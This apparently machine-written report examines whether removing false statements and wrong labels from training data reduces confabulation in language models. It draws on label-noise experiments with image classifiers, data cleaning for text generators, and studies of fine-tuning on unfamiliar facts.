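# Does cleaning errors out of pretraining data reduce confabulation?

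## Wrong labels in pretraining text, and what confabulation means

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It confabulates when it produces a plausible but false statement. For example, a user who asks for a researcher's birthday may get a specific date that is wrong, in the same tone as a correct one. Most papers call this "hallucination", which means the same thing here. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is false. A natural remedy is to remove the errors before training. How well this can work depends on where the model's false answers come from, since some repeat a false statement in the training text and others have no such source.

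Definitions of confabulation and hallucination differ on whether they include falsehoods a model learned from its training data. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, applies "confabulation" to false content that a system presents confidently, whatever its cause. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, limit the word to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude consistent errors that come from wrong training data. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measure hallucination against the training text and the user's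 input, and treat accuracy about the world as a separate category, "factuality". By their definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text is not hallucinating.

Under either of these narrower definitions, a falsehood that a model repeats from its training data does not count as a confabulation, so removing such falsehoods would not by itself reduce confabulation. It could even increase it, if the model began to guess where it used to repeat. Only the broad sense leaves open whether cleaning the data reduces confabulation, so the rest of this report uses that sense.

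### The label is the next word

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in a corpus from the tokens before it. For each prediction, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. A base model is the result of this stage, before any further training for instructions, preferences or refusals.

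The labels in pretraining are tokens already present in the text, as Stack Overflow's *How self-supervised language revolutionized natural language processing and gen AI* (2025) explains. The context serves as the input and the token that follows serves as the correct answer, so text that no person has annotated can still have wrong labels. For example, the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" yields several training examples. Most are harmless, such as the one that pairs the input "The capital" with the target "of". The last pairs "The capital of France is" with "Copenhagen", and the training program treats that target exactly as it would treat "Paris". Nothing in the procedure singles out the bad example, because pretraining text isn't marked as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses.

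Wrong targets of this kind are called label noise, a term from the study of classifiers. Junk text is a different problem. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made one kind of junk by shuffling the words of web documents and another by stringing together invented words of random letters. A shuffled sentence about France might read "of Paris capital France the is". No user will type the start of such a sentence and rely on what follows, so it teaches no wrong answer to a question anyone will ask. It may even teach something, since "France" and "Paris" still appear close together.

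Junk changes which contexts the model sees, while label noise changes what follows a given context. Mohri and colleagues hypothesize that language models are highly resistant to junk but that label noise can harm them. In their Copenhagen example, they expect that a model trained on enough copies of the sentence would learn the wrong capital. The distinction blurs at the first word of a document, where there is no context and nothing yet distinguishes a shuffled document from a normal one. The first words of shuffled documents are therefore misleading targets for predicting how normal text begins. Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of adding shuffled documents disappeared at that position.

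### From corpus frequencies to answers

Suppose a corpus states some fact many times in the same words, correctly in 95% of cases and with one particular wrong answer in the other 5%. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, with the remainder on the wrong one. Cross-entropy, the standard pretraining loss, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next:

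$$L(p) = -0.95\,\log p - 0.05\,\log(1-p)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.240 at *p* = 0.99 and 0.199 at *p* = 0.95, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at exactly *p* = 0.95. A model that gives the true answer a higher probability than its frequency in the corpus therefore has a higher loss, because the false answer still appears 5% of the time and each occurrence adds a large loss. With any number of competing answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accordingly treat pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to samples.

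The answer a user sees also depends on how the software turns probabilities into words. If it samples, drawing each answer in proportion to its probability, the model in the example repeats the falsehood about 5% of the time. If it always takes the most likely answer (greedy decoding), the falsehood never appears. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) lists sampling methods, which make text more varied, among the causes of hallucination. But if a falsehood makes up 60% of the statements about a fact, as a popular misconception might, greedy decoding repeats it every time, while sampling would give the right answer 40% of the time.

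The effect of wrong statements depends largely on whether they agree with one another. Random errors differ without a pattern, while coherent errors follow one rule or repeat one falsehood. Suppose 40% of the statements about a fact are correct and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers. The correct answer is then the most likely, so greedy decoding gets the fact right even though most of the statements are wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) works out the general case for a corpus that is half right. When the errors take *N* equally common forms, a model that only reproduces frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5/*N* to each wrong one. For any *N* of two or more, the correct answer is the most likely, even if the model has no preference for truth.

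The arithmetic describes an ideal model, whereas a real one has finite capacity and sees many facts only a few times, so it matches the frequencies only roughly. Later training shifts the probabilities again. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. They also note that such training reduces some common misconceptions.

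The 5% is also an average over contexts. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, and that a model can lower its loss by inferring which kind of document it is in. In the paper's simplified setting, statements come in pairs that are both true with probability ρ and otherwise both random. Knowing which kind of pair it is lowers the loss on the second statement by the binary entropy of ρ, which is one bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.29 bits when ρ is 0.95. The evidence from real text comes from news articles with annotated events. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so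 this is only indirect evidence about false claims. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that the falsehood in the example could have a probability well under 5% after an encyclopedic paragraph and well over 5% after a page of conspiracy theories.

### Copied errors and errors of generalization

A copied error is a false answer that repeats a false statement in the training text. Kalai and colleagues classify these errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and do not analyze them formally because they consider the statistics self-evident.

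An error of generalization is a false answer with no false source in the training text. The model produces it by extending what it learned to a question that the text did not settle. (In textbooks, "generalization error" instead means the expected loss on new data.) Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model had probably learned what birthdays look like without learning this one, since it is unlikely that three web pages had each printed a different wrong date. Kalai and colleagues also prove that errors of this kind can arise even when every statement in the corpus is true.

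Some researchers go further and play down noise altogether. *PretrainRL* (2026), a proposal for adding reinforcement learning to pretraining, argues that the deeper cause of factual hallucination is the training objective, which forces the model to fit a corpus that inevitably covers facts unevenly. It also advises against altering the corpus, since that can introduce new biases. The objective does explain why models get rare facts wrong, but it also makes them reproduce common falsehoods, so the argument does not establish how many false answers are of each kind.

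Cleaning can prevent some errors of generalization as well as copied errors, but it can also lead to new errors. If all the worked sums in a corpus follow one false rule, a model may apply the rule to a sum that the corpus doesn't contain. The wrong answer is an error of generalization by the definition above, because no passage states it, but correcting the corpus would prevent it. If the only statement about an obscure person's birthplace is false, deleting it prevents the copied error but leaves the model with no information about the birthplace, so the model may invent one. Replacing the false statement with the true one avoids this, but requires knowing the truth.

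### Four operations called "cleaning"

In discussions of training data, "cleaning" refers to at least four operations, and only one of them checks whether the text is true. The operations are easy to conflate. For example, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists automated fact-checking, human annotation and deduplication together as ways to verify that a dataset is reliable.

Only correcting or removing false statements involves checking whether the text is true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a method for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) that filters incorrect claims out of documents and merges the remaining claims into a new training set. This requires judging every claim, which takes a lot of work even for a small collection.

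Quality filtering keeps or drops whole documents by how useful they look. One of the filters that Mohri and colleagues tested scores how likely a document is to be in English. Another measures how much of it consists of repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases. A third requires at least two occurrences of common words from a short list that includes "the" and "of". The strictest pipeline adds deduplication and a trained quality classifier. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" is good English, repeats nothing and, ignoring capitalization, contains both "the" and "of". Such filters may remove false text that is also badly written, but they cannot recognize a well-written falsehood.

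Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text. This changes the frequencies that the model learns, and it can lower or raise the share of false statements. Suppose a corpus contains 60 identical copies of a false news item and 40 correct statements on the same point, each worded differently. Removing the duplicates leaves one false statement and 40 true ones, so the false share falls from 60% to about 2%. If the corpus instead contains 95 copies of one correct encyclopedia entry and five false statements, each worded differently, deduplication leaves one true statement and five false ones, so the false share rises from 5% to about 83%.

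Pruning discards examples based on a computed score, such as how badly another model predicts them, to train on less text or to spread training more evenly over facts. Both falsehoods and rare true facts can be surprising by such a measure.

### Measuring false answers

To tell whether any of these operations reduced confabulation, we have to count a model's wrong answers, but that count means little without the number of right answers and the number of questions the model didn't answer. The first three rows below show OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows are calculated by dividing those figures.

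| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the other model, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers. A test that awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing, because a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has no chance. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would earn one.

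A false-answer rate on its own misleads in the other direction, and publications differ in what they divide by. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted answers. On their questions drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 48% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 45%. These rates are similar, but the Llama model declined 83% of the questions and got 9% right, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 53% right. As a share of all questions, false answers were about 8% for the Llama model and 43% for GPT-4o.

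Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, instead divides a model's false answers by the number of questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46. That implies it gave false answers to about 22% of all questions, or more than two thirds of those it did not get right.

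Experiments on base models often avoid the issue by making the model choose among fixed options. The model then can't abstain, so the false-answer rate is 100% minus accuracy. When a model can decline to answer, cleaning may change its accuracy, abstention rate and false-answer rate, because a filter that drops a document for one false claim also drops the true statements around it. If false answers fall from 26% to 20% of all questions after cleaning, the model may now know the answers to some questions it previously got wrong, or it may have stopped answering them. Telling which happened requires the accuracy and abstention rates.

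## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Much of the oldest evidence on wrong labels comes from image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Each training example pairs one picture with one label, so an experimenter can easily study label noise by changing some of the training labels, leaving the test set alone and measuring how far accuracy falls. Most of the experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes).

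### Memorizing wrong labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A small version of the Inception network still learned the assigned labels for all the training pictures. It classified 9.78% of test pictures correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with about 86% when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels and then scored 0.11% on the test set, where guessing would score 0.1%.

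Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labeling of *n* examples that have *d* input values each. Their CIFAR-10 pictures had 2,352 input values, so about 102,000 weights would be enough for all 50,000 labels, and the Inception network had about 1.65 million. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fit all of them, and test accuracy declined steadily as the randomized share grew. A large network can therefore store individual false labels while still learning from the true ones.

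Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels. When they randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fit most of its training labels, then fell as it memorized the random ones. Pictures of cats have features in common, so what a network learns from one correct label helps with the others, but it has to learn each random label separately. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the memorization without hurting accuracy on real data.

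Recent work mostly confirms that networks learn the true classes before they memorize wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained simple networks on data with 40% wrong labels. After five passes, the networks gave the true class for 95.7% of the mislabeled examples and the wrong label for at most 3%. By 200 passes, they had memorized at least 96% of the wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports the same sequence on synthetic data. Early in training, the network did not predict the wrong label for any mislabeled example, and it began to learn those labels only later.

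Networks usually fit the right labels before the wrong ones, but the order can reverse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fit the wrong labels first, on modular arithmetic and on MNIST, when every training step used the whole dataset. The suggested reason is that a wrong label can then affect the weights more than a right one. Language models train on batches that are a tiny fraction of the corpus, so they seem more likely to follow the usual order, but none of these experiments tested that.

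### When wrong labels outnumber right ones

Randomizing a label also removes a correct one, so the noisier datasets in these experiments contained less correct information. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the two effects. They kept all the correctly labeled examples and added *a* examples with uniformly random labels for each one. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so with *C* classes the expected shares of the labels are:

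$$\text{right class: }\frac{1+a/C}{1+a}\qquad\qquad\text{each wrong class: }\frac{a/C}{1+a}$$

The MNIST experiments went up to *a* = 100. At that level, on average, 11 of every 101 labels were correct (10.9%) and each wrong digit accounted for 10 (9.9%). The best network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. The table applies the formula to the noisiest setting tested on each dataset.

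| | Classes | Random labels per clean label | Share of right class | Share of each wrong class | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (right class among five guesses) |

A lead of one percentage point is enough on MNIST because the dataset is large. It has about 6,000 clean examples of each digit, so at *a* = 100 the images of each digit have roughly 66,000 right labels and 60,000 of each wrong label. Random variation would almost never reverse a lead that large. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the effects of random wrong labels roughly cancel out within a batch, while those of the right labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made their networks more robust.

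This robustness requires more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels at *a* = 10 and about 10,000 at *a* = 50. Clean labels always worked better than the same number of noisy ones. Rolnick and colleagues also found that losing correct examples hurt more than adding wrong ones, so a cleaning method that discards both could do more harm than good.

The right class can lose its lead when the errors favor one wrong class. Suppose that a fraction *b* of the added labels all name the same wrong class and the rest remain uniform. For each clean label, the right class then has 1 + (1 − *b*)*a*/*C* labels and the favored wrong class has *ab* + (1 − *b*)*a*/*C*. Both counts include (1 − *b*)*a*/*C*, so the right class leads only while *ab* is less than 1. At *a* = 100, it loses its lead once *b* exceeds 1%. At 1%, one label for the favored class cancels each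 clean label, and the other 99 add equally to both classes. If all the added labels name the same wrong class, that class leads once they outnumber the clean ones.

Rolnick and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, gradually raising the share of labels that named one wrong class until it equaled the share that named the right class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two shares were nearly equal, then dropped.

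Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) later proved a more general condition in *Label Noise*. If the right label is the most common one for every kind of input, training that ignores the noise approaches the best possible accuracy with enough data. Where a wrong label is more common, no method that uses only the noisy labels can reliably correct it. For uniform noise, the limit is a wrong-label share of (*C* − 1)/*C*, where *C* is the number of classes, or 90% with ten classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had already proved that certain neural networks tolerate uniform noise up to this limit.

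The overall share of wrong labels therefore doesn't predict the damage well. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of image labels with real human mistakes, 40% of the labels are wrong. But Zhu and colleagues estimate that for at most about 4% of the pictures, a particular wrong label is more likely than the right one.

These theorems assume unlimited data, and on a finite dataset a large network can memorize the noise and lose accuracy. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by taking features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and fitting only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. The classifier reached 95.7% accuracy with the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that label-free pretraining on CIFAR-10's own pictures also raised accuracy at every noise level tested, so the benefit may not depend on the many other pictures DINOv2 had learned from.

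### Finding and removing the wrong labels

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced in a paper of that name, is a widely used method for finding label errors without any set of labels known to be correct. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into four parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three. A model that had trained on a wrong label might have memorized it, and would then see nothing odd about it.
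2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives that class over all the examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if its probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable. Suppose the threshold for "dog" is 0.8. A picture labeled "fox" to which the model gives a 0.9 probability of "dog" counts as a dog with the wrong label.
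4. Count the flagged examples for each pair of given and suspected labels, and scale the counts to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each other class.
5. Remove the suspected errors and train a new model, giving more weight to the classes that lost more examples.

The separate thresholds matter because a model can be systematically more confident about some classes than others. The method assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends on the true class, not on the individual picture.

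On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, ordinary training reached 60.2% accuracy. After cleaning, the three best variants of the method reached 86.7% to 87.1%. The cleaned runs could also use co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other, but co-teaching alone reached only 62.9%. The default variant found 91% of the wrong labels, and 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On 50,000 examples, it would remove about 18,200 wrong labels and 5,100 right ones, cutting the share of wrong labels from 40% to about 7%. When 70% of the labels were wrong, cleaning helped much less, raising accuracy from 27% to 41% at best.

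The gains were smaller on data without artificial noise. Removing flagged pictures from ImageNet improved accuracy only moderately. People checked 500 of the flagged pictures and found a real problem in 58%, including pictures that fit several classes as well as plain errors.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a broader test with a newer detection method. Removing the flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, so the improvement depended on which examples were removed. Confident learning did equally well, averaging 90.3% accuracy against the newer method's 90.2%. On datasets with clean labels, removal made almost no difference. Correcting labels can also help. In one example from *Adaptive Label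 Error Detection* (2026), Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues fine-tuned a medical image classifier on corrected data, which cut its test errors by 33.8%.

Cleaning can also fail to help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of 870,514 apps the store will remove. None of the methods tested for discarding suspected errors improved the model, and discarding more examples made it worse because useful ones were lost too. The test labels probably contained the same kinds of errors, which would hide some of any benefit from cleaning.

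Hard examples look like mislabeled ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined 1,892 ImageNet validation pictures that all 66 classifiers trained on labeled images got wrong. The label was wrong for 61% of them, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. The other 39% had correct labels, so a filter that removed every picture the classifiers got wrong would also remove more than 700 valid but difficult examples.

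### Wrong labels in pretraining

In the experiments so far, networks were trained on noisy labels and tested on the same task. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead studied networks pretrained on one dataset and adapted to another. They pretrained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels changed at random. In a second series, they pretrained networks on captioned pictures, with captions swapped between pictures. They then froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using new data.

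When the new training and test pictures were of the same kind, 5% or 10% noise in pretraining slightly improved accuracy, and more noise reduced it. When the test pictures differed in style, for example clip art after training on photographs, accuracy fell at every noise level. The suggested explanation is that noise spreads the network's features over more dimensions. A little spreading helps separate familiar classes, but it also weakens the dominant features, which transfer best to unfamiliar pictures. *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to another architecture, more kinds of noise and other tasks, and found the same pattern.

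The benefit appears only after training on new labels. Without that training, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.96% with clean labels to 79.18% with 5% label noise and 73.11% with 30%. The ImageNet result is the closer comparison for confabulation, since a base model answers questions directly from what it learned in pretraining. Later training on clean data can reduce the effect of the original errors. *Good Enough?* (2025) reports that pretraining label quality made little difference to networks that outline organs in medical scans, once they had been fine-tuned on clean scans.

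### Thousands of examples per class, one mention per fact

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and ImageNet has about 1,300. If 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong, each class still has 3,000 correct examples, and they resemble one another. But a language model may see a particular fact only once. Someone's birthday can't be inferred from other people's birthdays, so if the training data gives it only once and gets it wrong, there are no correct examples to outweigh the error.

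A network trained on MNIST with 89% of the labels wrong was still right 91% of the time. If a corpus stated each of many unrelated facts once, and 89% of the statements were false, a model that learned them all perfectly would be wrong 89% of the time. Another difference is that a classifier outputs only its most likely class. A language model that sampled its answers would be wrong about 89% of the time even if its training data had the same proportions of right and wrong answers as the MNIST labels, because the right answer would have a probability of only 10.9%.

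Confident learning has the same limitation. It detects an error when a model trained on the other examples confidently predicts a different label. A model that has not seen a person's birthday has no basis for such a prediction, so the method can't distinguish a true date from a false one. The results from image classifiers apply better to facts that a corpus states many times, and to rules, such as those of arithmetic, where one example is evidence about others.

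## Cleaning paired examples for text generation and fine-tuning

A wrong birthday is hard to detect when nothing else in the corpus mentions it, but much easier when each training example includes the information its text should convey. For example, a summarizer learns from articles paired with summaries, so a program can check each summary against its article. Some of the largest improvements from cleaning come from tasks like this.

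### Restaurant descriptions

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, studied programs that turn a structured record into a sentence. They used the E2E dataset, which pairs restaurant records with descriptions by crowd workers. A record has up to eight attributes, such as name, food, price range and area. The workers often left attributes out, and sometimes added or changed them. For example, one record places a coffee shop called Cotto by the riverside, but one of its descriptions puts it in the city centre. By an earlier estimate, up to 40% of the data had omissions or additions.

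Dušek and colleagues corrected the records rather than the descriptions. Their script searched each description for phrases that express an attribute, then rewrote the record to match. After cleaning, the record for that description of Cotto lists the restaurant's area as the city centre. They checked 200 examples by hand and found that the script had made mistakes in 39.

They then trained TGen, a neural text generator, separately on the original and cleaned data. The standard version of TGen has a reranker, which picks the candidate description that best matches the record. The table shows errors on the original test set as a share of all attributes.

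| | Added | Missing | Wrong value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranker, original data | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% |
| No reranker, cleaned data | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.21% | 0.97% |
| Reranker, original data | 0.14% | 4.11% | 0.03% | 4.27% |
| Reranker, cleaned data | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

Cleaning cut the total error rate by 94% without the reranker and by 97% with it. On a cleaned test set, which has more varied records, it cut the rate by 83% without the reranker and by 79% with it.

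Almost all of the improvement came from omissions, which aren't confabulations. Added and wrong attributes together were already rare, and they rose from 0.17% to 0.41% without the reranker and fell from 0.17% to 0.10% with it. SC-LSTM, another generator, improved only from 31.5% to 29.4%, and it added more false attributes after cleaning than before. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence that generators learn to omit things from incomplete training data, but it provides little evidence about invented content.

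### Summaries with unsupported content

Summarizers more often add content that the source doesn't support. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) gives an example from Cochrane, a dataset that pairs abstracts of medical reviews with summaries by experts. Some summaries say the evidence is current to a certain date, although the abstract doesn't give one. Models fine-tuned on these pairs learned to include the statement, but with incorrect dates.

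When a training summary includes a date that can't be worked out from the abstract, the model can still lower its loss by learning where dates appear and what they usually look like. It then writes a plausible date when it summarizes a new abstract. The model can learn to invent dates this way even if every date in the training summaries is correct.

Flores and Cohan fine-tuned BART, a model often used for summarization, on five datasets. They counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was missing from the source. They used the same test to clean the training data, dropping either the sentence with the unsupported item or the whole example. They also tried loss truncation, an earlier method that ignores training examples with unusually high loss. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one hallucination.

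| Dataset | No cleaning | Loss truncation | Drop sentence | Drop example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| Cochrane (medical) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi (medical) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.8% | 22.3% |

The paper's headline reductions of 26.8% on CNN/DailyMail and 3.3% on XSum are in percentage points and are measured against loss truncation. Compared with no cleaning, the rate fell by 36.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 7.6 on XSum.

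Dropping whole examples removed 35% of the CNN/DailyMail training data but lowered the hallucination rate by only 1.4 points. Dropping sentences may have worked better partly because it shortened the training summaries, and a shorter output has fewer chances to include an unsupported name. The two methods are almost the same on XSum because each summary is a single sentence. Each method removed about 46% of the examples, and most outputs still contained a hallucination.

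Loss truncation relies on bad examples having high loss, which is only weakly true. After one pass through the Cochrane data, examples with unsupported items had an average loss of 0.65, compared with 0.44 for the others. The difference was larger for the items themselves, at 1.59 for unsupported ones and 0.33 for supported ones. On XSum, however, the unsupported items had the lower loss, perhaps because the starting model had already trained on that dataset. Loss is therefore a less reliable guide to unsupported content than a comparison with the source.

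### Tracing errors to the examples that taught them

Contrastive error attribution, which Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) introduced in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, works backward from a model's mistakes:

1. Collect a few outputs with the same kind of error, and correct each by hand with as few changes as possible.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train one for a few steps on the corrected outputs and the other on the erroneous ones.
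3. Measure the loss of both copies on every training example, and subtract the second from the first. A high score means that the example fits the error better than the correction.
4. Train a classifier to distinguish the 500 examples with the highest scores from the 500 with the lowest, and use it to flag others.
5. Remove the flagged examples and train a new model.

Ladhak and colleagues first tested the method on errors they had planted. When an XSum article and its summary both mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary half the time. This affected 1.2% of the training data. They made similar swaps with three other pairs of places, and the trained model reproduced the errors in new summaries. Starting from five mistakes for each pair, the method found the altered examples with an average precision of 93%. The best existing method, a keyword search, reached 13%.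 Without the corrections, the method's score for one of the pairs fell from 96% to 18%.

They then applied the method to a model that summarized *New York Times* articles. The model named people who were not in the article in 18.05% of its summaries. They used 20 corrected summaries to choose 50,000 training examples to remove, which cut the rate to 5.24%. Removing the same number of examples chosen by other methods left the rate above 14%, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement. Removing the 23,000 training summaries that named someone missing from the article cut the rate to 7.14%.

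The invented names are generalization errors, because no training example contained a false statement about the new article. Cleaning still prevented many of them by removing the examples that had taught the model to add names. Ladhak and colleagues caution that the method assumes the errors come from noisy data and may help less when the data is already clean.

### Unfamiliar true facts

The same mechanism can make true examples harmful. When a model answers a question without a source document, it has to rely on what it has already learned. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fine-tuning a model to answer "1987" when asked for the birth year of one John Estes. If the model learned nothing about Estes in pretraining, fine-tuning rewards it for producing a plausible year, and it may then do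 the same for anyone else it has learned nothing about.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of such examples on PaLM 2-M, a Google model. They asked the model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They labelled a fact "HighlyKnown" if the model consistently got it right and "Unknown" if it never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, all true.

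The model learned the Unknown facts slowly, and as it did, its errors on facts it had known before increased roughly linearly. After training only on Unknown facts until it had learned them, it answered 55.8% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, compared with 95.6% if training stopped early. Removing the Unknown examples, or changing their answers to "I don't know", also reduced the loss of accuracy.

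In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When trained without the unknown facts, it reached 96%.

They also tested whether the model had learned to guess or the new facts had interfered with old ones. They taught it facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of facts grew, while random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts. Learned guessing should have caused similar forgetting with both, so the result points to interference between similar names. However, the test covered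 only questions that the model could originally answer, so it doesn't rule out learned guessing about people the model had never heard of.

Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of the damage without removing any data. They added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities too far from those of an earlier copy. With the penalty, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it.

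The distribution of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used biographies of invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first taught a model some of the biographies, so they knew which facts were familiar to it. They then fine-tuned it on data in which every example of one attribute, such as field of study, was unfamiliar. Accuracy on familiar facts about that attribute fell by more than half, with smaller losses on the other attributes and on real-world questions.

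Dang and colleagues found that even a few unfamiliar examples greatly reduced accuracy if the training set had no familiar examples of the same attribute. When they kept the familiar examples, accuracy declined slowly until the unfamiliar ones dominated. Adding a small number of familiar facts late in training restored much of the lost accuracy. A filter that discards facts because they are already familiar to the model could therefore increase confabulation.

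### Training on the model's own text

If unfamiliar facts are harmful, a model's own answers may be better training data than an encyclopedia, even when many of those answers are wrong. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares training on Wikipedia text with training on text the model itself wrote, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

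Besides filtering claims against Wikipedia, the experimenters tried filtering them by the model's internal activations. They trained a small classifier on labeled claims about other subjects to predict from those activations whether a claim was true. They kept the number of claims per training text the same in all conditions. The table shows the results for biographies by one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

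| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
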